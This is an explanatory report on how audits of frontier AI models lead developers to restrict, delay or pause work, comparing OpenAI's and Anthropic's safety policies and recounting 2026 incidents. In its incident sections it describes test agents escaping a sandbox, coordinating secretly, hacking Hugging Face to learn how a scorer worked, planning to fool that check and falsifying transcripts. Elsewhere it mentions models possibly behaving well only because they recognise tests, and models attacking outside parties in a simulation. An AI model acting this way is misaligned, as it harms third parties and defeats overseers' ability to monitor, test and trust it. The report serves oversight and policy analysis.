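# Do dangers found in audits of frontier AI models lead developers to stop, and rivals to delay with them?

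## What can an audit find, and what can a developer do about it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and software, solve mathematical problems and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks without a person guiding each step. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. The same models can help a criminal break into a bank's computers or assist with work on a dangerous virus, and they sometimes do things nobody asked them to do. Developers therefore examine their models for dangers and let some outsiders do so too. Such an examination is called an audit, and a single test or set of tests within it is called an evaluation.

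Some specialists use "audit" more strictly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve it for work by independent third parties with deep access to a company's non-public information, because they think outsiders are right to distrust a company that checks its own work. The wider sense is more useful for asking what follows from a finding, because a developer's own staff run many of the tests and its managers decide what to do about a bad result. Acting on a bad result takes time, which rivals may use to catch up or pull ahead.

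### Making and testing a frontier model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. Developers then refine it in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model it released that September, its models learn at this stage to write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a dangerous ability can appear after the tests have already been run. Post-training can also instil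 bad habits such as cheating, which can earn the model reward if the grader doesn't detect it.

A developer's employees often use a model as a coding agent or research assistant before its release, which is called internal use. The developer then releases the model to everyone or to selected customers, usually keeping it on servers the developer controls. If the developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model, it is an open-weight model.

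Tests can come at any of these points. For Astra, OpenAI monitored training runs and evaluated the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers and users intend) before employees could use it widely. It restricted internal use at first, ran a long battery of tests before release, and now monitors customers' sessions for unauthorised actions. The check before wide internal use was new, and followed an accident that an audit in the week before release would have come too late to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, were taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly sealed environment. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the Center for AI Safety, recounts how they broke out, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers.

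The developer's own testers see the most, including early versions of the model and its raw chain of thought, while outsiders see what the developer grants them. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, a version of Astra without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Apollo Research, which looks for deception, had three days with the model and high-volume access to its chain of thought on two of them.

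METR, another non-profit evaluator, got further in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR did not tie the exercise to any product launch. In exchange, each company could redact material about itself or leave the exercise silently, and METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgement calls. *Landmark new METR report*, from 80,000 Hours, describes how a METR tester also spent three weeks inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works in the company with access like an employee's. The tester was instructed to think like a malicious version of Anthropic's model Claude.

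Governments also test models, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute and an American counterpart in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Testing in the United States is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Another law firm, Skadden, advised developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for up to 30 days of government access, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The White House settled its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). OpenAI's president,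 Greg Brockman, confirmed that Astra went through the standard government testing and that officials asked for no changes, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

These arrangements can change within months. American officials asked developers to keep unreleased models away from the British institute, then dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story in The Straits Times. The White House had asked officials at the American centre to report informally to one of its offices, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November. The request raised doubts about the centre's independence.

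Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for how far to trust the result of an outside audit. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice, and even there auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

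An audit can find a dangerous capability, meaning something harmful the model can do. It can also find misalignment, a tendency to act against what the developer or user intends. Two results for Astra in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) show how much the two differ.

The capability result comes from ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the research group Epoch AI, it uses 41 already patched security flaws in V8, the part of the Chromium browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, the repair and a short description, and has to build an exploit, or working attack. OpenAI says a grader checks for 16 signs of progress, ranging from reaching the faulty code, to crashing the program, to running any code the attacker likes. A model that reaches the last step in any of five attempts earns full marks for that flaw.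 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

Part of that score may come from memory. In one task Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one, and got in through that. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate trial under expert supervision, it broke out of a well-protected browser after 29 hours and needed another 12 to make the attack work on the official release. These results are stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score, since Astra cannot have remembered flaws that nobody had discovered. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful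 attack on a fully hardened target. Although the evidence was somewhat mixed, OpenAI took the cautious reading and classed Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

For the tendency result, OpenAI used ExploitGym, another collection of hacking exercises, in which the model proves success by retrieving a secret string. OpenAI picked the hardest exercises and planted a second secret as a decoy in a neighbouring part of the test infrastructure, which the model was not supposed to attack. Reaching the decoy took real effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoy in 56% of tests. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of tests.

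So the more capable model behaved better, at least in this test, but there is dispute over how much the zero result proves. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services under unusual conditions, with the cyber safeguards off. The UK institute ran a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident during a difficult hacking task. Astra attacked outside parties, for example by inserting malicious code into open-source software. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more plainly.

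A model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in about half of its samples at maximum reasoning effort, and concluded that the low counts of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence in either direction. Transformer, a publication on AI, worried that Astra might be behaving well just to pass. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, could not rule out that the model was faking. The critics have a point, but awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If Astra attacked in the British simulation only because it had correctly guessed that nothing there was real, that result overstates the danger.

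A clean result is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability or a dangerous tendency. When a model fails at a hacking task, the testers may have prompted it badly, which is why OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound. A model that behaves well may have recognised the test, or the testers may not have found the situation that brings out the bad behaviour. Testers who study tendencies often don't consider whether the bad act would work. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic said that it wanted to know the most concerning actions a model might attempt, whatever their chance of success, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had already distinguished tendencies from capabilities. It proposed a system for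 reporting dangerous capabilities to government, and separately listed a model's "propensity to cause extreme harm" as something else that might be worth reporting.

The remedy depends on whether the audit finds a dangerous capability or a dangerous tendency. A model that can write exploits is working as its makers intended, and defenders want the same skill for finding and repairing flaws. The developer therefore has to control who can use it, by training the model to refuse attackers, filtering requests, giving the strongest version only to vetted customers, and guarding the parameters against theft. These controls help little if the model itself goes after forbidden targets, since it can do so without a malicious user and from inside the developer's own network. In that case the developer has to change the training and test the model again, keeping it isolated and closely monitored in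 the meantime. OpenAI divides the risk in the same way, and notes that unauthorised action by the model is a danger during development as well as after release. A bad tendency is also more dangerous in a more capable model, since a weak model that attacks its surroundings mostly fails.

### From added safeguards to withdrawal

The table runs roughly from the mildest response to the strongest.

| Response | What changes | What can carry on |
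|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | The model refuses more; filters and monitors catch more | Training, internal use, release |
| Restrict access | Only vetted users get the model, or its riskiest abilities | Training, internal use, sales to other users |
| Delay release | The launch moves to a later date | Training, internal use |
| Limit internal use | Employees lose the model or work under tighter controls | Training |
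| Halt some training | Certain training runs stop | Other runs, use of existing models |
| Abandon the model | The developer gives it up for good | Work on other models |
| Withdraw a model in use | Customers lose something they already rely on | Work on a replacement |

Developers combine these measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found them layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less harm. OpenAI's Astra refuses 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI at first opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not comply with the new safeguards until the work complied. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI has also rolled back some updates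 that had made its models sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. The developer of an open-weight model can hardly withdraw it, because other people already hold copies, so it has to act on a finding before release or largely lose the chance.

The ranking is only rough, because how long a measure lasts matters as much as what kind it is. Stopping one training run for two days is a smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished product for six months.

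For the same reason, a reader learns very little from the phrase "the company paused." A company that delays a launch spares the public a risk of misuse, but its researchers can keep training the model and using it to build the next one, so its position in the race may hardly change. A company that stops a large training run but keeps selling its existing model may slow its own development while leaving the public exposed to misuse of that model. OpenAI wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks, held some larger runs back for longer and delayed parts of Astra's release, while smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls. A headline saying that OpenAI paused Astra would be only partly true. American legislators have drawn the same distinction in the proposed Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of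 a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary.

### When a finding causes a halt

A halt stops a particular activity (training, internal use or release) until the developer meets a stated condition. A delay postpones a step the developer still plans to take. In a coordinated delay, two or more developers or countries each hold back on the understanding that the others will too. Two companies whose launches slip in the same month without that understanding have not coordinated.

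A halt that follows a finding may have another cause, since launches slip for many reasons, including shortages of computing power, bugs, lawsuits and a rival's timing. The best evidence would be a dated plan from before the finding to go ahead with the activity, and a later dated decision to stop it that cites the finding. The condition for restarting should also fit the danger. If a company says it stopped training because its test environment leaked, and restarts once it has sealed the environment, that supports its explanation. If it restarts because a competitor has launched something, the leak was at most part of the reason for the halt.

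OpenAI's account of its pause is strong on the last point, since the company says it restarted its large training run after new safety and security requirements were in place. It is a less clear example of an audit leading to a halt. The models escaped during an evaluation, but the response was set off by a real break-in, which the victim detected and no planned test had predicted. The account also comes from OpenAI itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Such access could settle whether a run really stopped and who decided to stop it.

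For now, the known cases are a skewed sample. A company that stops and then releases a safer model has good reason to publicise the fact, while one that quietly drops a dangerous model may never tell anyone. O'Brien and colleagues found several disincentives to reporting such discoveries to government. Counting published halts therefore can't reliably show how often dangerous findings lead developers to stop.

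## What have developers promised to do when a danger is found?

Developers have written frontier safety policies, which state in advance what they will do about some of the dangers their tests might reveal. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its policy. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Sixteen companies agreed to have one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR counts twelve companies that have published theirs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

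The developer first describes a threshold, a level of capability at which it expects severe harm to become noticeably more likely. It might choose the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. It then runs evaluations to see whether a new model has reached that level. If the model has, the developer needs certain safeguards, such as filters that block requests about weapons and protection against theft of the model's parameters. If the safeguards are missing or don't work, the developer has to delay either the model's release or its further development, depending on the policy and the threshold.

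The purpose of promising early is to commit the company before it knows what it will have to give up to keep the promise. Once a finished model is waiting for launch, everyone involved has a reason to interpret the test results favorably.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could cause "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI describes a High and a Critical level for each kind.

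| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or takes a biological threat through its whole engineering cycle unaided |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets |
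| AI self-improvement | Amounts to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

At the High level, OpenAI may keep training the model but must guard it against theft. If the model is High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs working safeguards against misuse before release. If it is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

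A model is rated Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no person involved. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's defenders don't yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user supplies only a broad goal.

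OpenAI does not define "many" or "hardened" with a number, so its staff have to judge whether a model qualifies. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It objected to the High threshold because a model might make human hackers far more effective, which would be alarming enough, well before it automated their work. The critic was not very worried about cyber misuse in general, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers once people start abusing it.

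For all three capabilities, OpenAI's instruction at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could satisfy that condition alone just by writing the safeguards down, but elsewhere in the framework it also commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so it has to meet the standard too. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, and it leaves open whether "further development" covers only that model or its successors too.

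A test score does not automatically trigger the promised measures. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior employees. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or attacks by human experts. If the group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it reads a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours narrow restrictions over broad halts.

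OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person appoints the group's members, can decide without hearing from the group, and can accept whatever risk remains. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process and can review decisions. The board itself can reverse them, so any real resistance to a determined chief executive would have to come from the board.

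All three categories are capabilities. OpenAI lists some worrying tendencies, such as hiding abilities from testers and undermining safeguards, separately as "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level. These tendencies affect what OpenAI must do only indirectly. If a model is High or Critical in biology, for example, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would hold up against the tendencies too. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was largely a failure of tendency rather than capability. OpenAI had not classed any of the models involved as Critical, so the instruction to halt did not apply, and the training pause that followed went beyond what the framework required.

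In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the framework was too narrow and said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing text. It also described a rule more concrete than anything in the framework. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers single activities rather than whole models.

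A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, training continues until somebody establishes a danger. OpenAI called safety cases aspirational, though, and was still writing the rules.

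The framework in use therefore remains version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update was finished. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by then, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but OpenAI judged Astra's release under version 2.

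### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, grouping safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", each for more dangerous models than the last. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the safety procedures.

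The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the surrounding rules loosened while the promise stayed in place. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Two months later it decided that its security for the third level did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. Some of the reasons Anthropic gave for these changes are good. Fixed tests can miss a new danger, and the three-month schedule had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality in testing. But each change also left more to be judged when a decision had to be made.

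Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. The new text has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At the highest threshold, for example, they would have a developer make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

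Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so one company's pause may not reduce it. If a careful company stops and others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen, but it changed the policy because it thought it likely.

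Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but attached conditions to them:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

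A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help terrorists design a new pathogen would not trigger either promise unless it also met that definition. Anthropic's plans for such a model include protections at least as strong as its present ones over a wider range of uses, but no promise to halt development.

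Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic and a less careful rival are close together. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, an option it made explicit in version 3.1, in April 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on 2 December.

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with more disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, decide how to respond to it, and then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In some cases Anthropic must also let an outside reviewer read the report with most redactions removed and publish a critique. Anthropic (2026)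 said the whole rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and open its decisions to more scrutiny.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw its withdrawal of the pause commitment as a broken promise, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The dispute is partly about what Anthropic had promised. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses among the sirens, and that people should hold it to account for that. Another view in the discussion was that the policy had never been quite so binding, although Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. The critics have the better case on the pause, because a policy is still a promise while it stands, even if the company reserves the right to rewrite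 it. Anthropic withdrew this promise before the situation it feared had come about.

A company can hold back without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. But rivals and governments can't plan on a pause that a company hasn't promised.

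### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

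The reasoning is strongest for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model refuses least. If a capable model is freely available without filters, OpenAI's filters stop few attacks and mostly hinder legitimate users, including people defending their own networks. OpenAI writes that a rival's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

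The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment. One company's misaligned model does not make another's safer, and releasing both exposes the public to two sources of accidents instead of one. OpenAI's clause makes no exception for misalignment, but its first condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, ought to rule out most such cases if OpenAI applies it honestly.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, object more broadly that several developers measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI's third condition gives some protection against this. If two companies each had to stay more protective than the other, neither could use the other's cuts to justify going lower still. But OpenAI could still lower its standards to just above those of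 the least careful developer.

Such clauses also depend on facts that a company can rarely establish. Developers don't show each other their internal safeguards, and each has an incentive to think its rivals are careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgement.

Both companies at least commit to being open about using this excuse. OpenAI has to acknowledge publicly that it is adjusting its safeguards. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk others already create, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and precautions with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge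 when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. This guards against the common problem of each company considering its own contribution negligible while nobody assesses the total risk.

### Twelve policies compared

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined all twelve published policies in December 2025. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, weighted them, and scored every company on each one, recording their reasons and the passage behind each score. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge. Among other things, they checked whether each company had committed to pause development or deployment if it could not achieve the required controls.

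Among the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it was willing to accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

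The wording on stopping was even looser. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. A company that says it "may consider" a pause can keep its word by briefly considering one and then continuing development. Stelling and colleagues allow that such discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain, but it prevents outsiders from predicting what a company will do or checking afterwards whether it kept its commitment.

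The scores measure written policies, and a company may behave well despite a poor policy or ignore a good one. The scoring involves judgement, and gives more credit for having a commitment than for its quality. The scores are also dated, as the top-ranked company has since dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

### What the law adds

According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act draw on these voluntary policies.

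SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes vague promises safer for a company than firm ones, because the state may be able to enforce an unconditional commitment to halt but can do very little with "may consider". A $1 million fine is also small compared with the cost of stopping a frontier training run.

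In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) set out its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices meet SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices beyond what the law requires. If the instruction to halt at Critical is one of those practices, California may be unable to enforce it.

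The European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more than publication. Signing it is one way for a developer to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which imposes duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. METR (2025) interprets the code as requiring companies to describe how they will carry out their commitments to assess and mitigate systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly has a section on determining whether a systemic risk is acceptable. A developer that has to make that determination is closer to a duty to stop than one that only has to publish its methods, because it must decide what happens when the risk is unacceptable. But the developer makes the first judgement itself, using the same evaluations and many of the same people as under its voluntary policy.

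## When have developers actually stopped?

Developers held back releases long before they held back training. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model unusually fluent for its day, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive writing. It published larger versions over the year and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that June that the model had revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity", with possible disruption to finance, critical infrastructure and national security. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened OpenAI's staged launch of Astra that September to the restricted release of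 Mythos.

Halts in training are more recent. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the summer 2026 pause was the first time OpenAI had interrupted any of its AI development over safety.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI runs many of its tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that can keep a model off the internet. In the spring of 2026 these sandboxes had a weak point, because models could install software from Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network, and Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch new packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent (a model working through a task on its own) first left a note in Artifactory for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. Two weeks later an agent found a way to make Artifactory send internet requests for it.

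An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the emergency did not know how far it went. By 4 July the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it broke down. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after an interruption of four days at most, even though it now had two warnings from its own staff and systems.

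On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the hacking test in which a model has to retrieve a secret string. Some were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and others were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents ran without many of the safeguards in customers' versions, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have no solution.

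Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the next five days in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that agents stuck on impossible tasks noticed one another's traffic in Artifactory and set up a new message board there. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

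In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as a search for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its secret strings, so they could already produce the right string for any task. But they had also read the published paper on the test and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the string by exploiting the intended flaw. They looked for ways to fool that check, such as altering the target programs or the records of their own actions. They targeted Hugging Face because it might hold other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. These efforts were unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

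The attack took about three days. On 10 July an agent found valid Hugging Face logins that were publicly available online and shared them with the others. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the company's servers. The agents then spread to several clusters of machines and collected credentials for databases, code and cloud services. Some agents declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in.

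Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered its own part only after an alert on 19 July about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July. Forlini wrote that the models had also hacked four other services. OpenAI described these as smaller intrusions, in which the models used exposed credentials to enter one account on each service.

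OpenAI then stopped several things for different lengths of time. It deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to researchers. It also stopped frontier models on its research clusters from running any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI says it reopened a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the jobs one by one. It halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, the two-week pause that made the headlines, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Forlini reported that other research and work on customers' products continued.

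OpenAI has not given dates for the two-week halt, but it fell between the alert on 19 July and 18 August, when OpenAI described it in the past tense. The company says it used the time to better isolate its training systems, widen its monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then restarted only smaller-scale work. The halt therefore seems to have lasted somewhat longer than two weeks for the most ambitious training, and somewhat less for research that never depended on the affected systems.

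Outsiders have confirmed the danger much better than they have confirmed the halt. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they point out. However, they found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. Their remit excluded OpenAI's repairs, so the only evidence for the length and extent of the training halt is OpenAI's own account.

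OpenAI has also given slightly different reasons for its measures. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini, and Axios reported that the company presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. Both accounts can be true, because by early August the company had a second reason for concern.

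### The partial pause on Astra

The two-week halt also covered some of the training of Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release, although Astra had no part in the break-in. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of results from its planned evaluations of Astra and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day, before it had finished testing.

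Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI set stricter rules for working with the model, including isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, encryption of the parameters, and monitoring of every agent built on it. It then paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet comply and let the rest continue. By 18 August, some training and evaluation met the rules, but a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

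This was milder than the phrase "halt further development" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests. But that instruction applies to models that have reached Critical, and OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra had. Some news reports missed that distinction. Forlini wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI's own post that day still said only that Astra "may" have reached that level. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then it had more evidence, including a trial in which Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account complete control of the machine.

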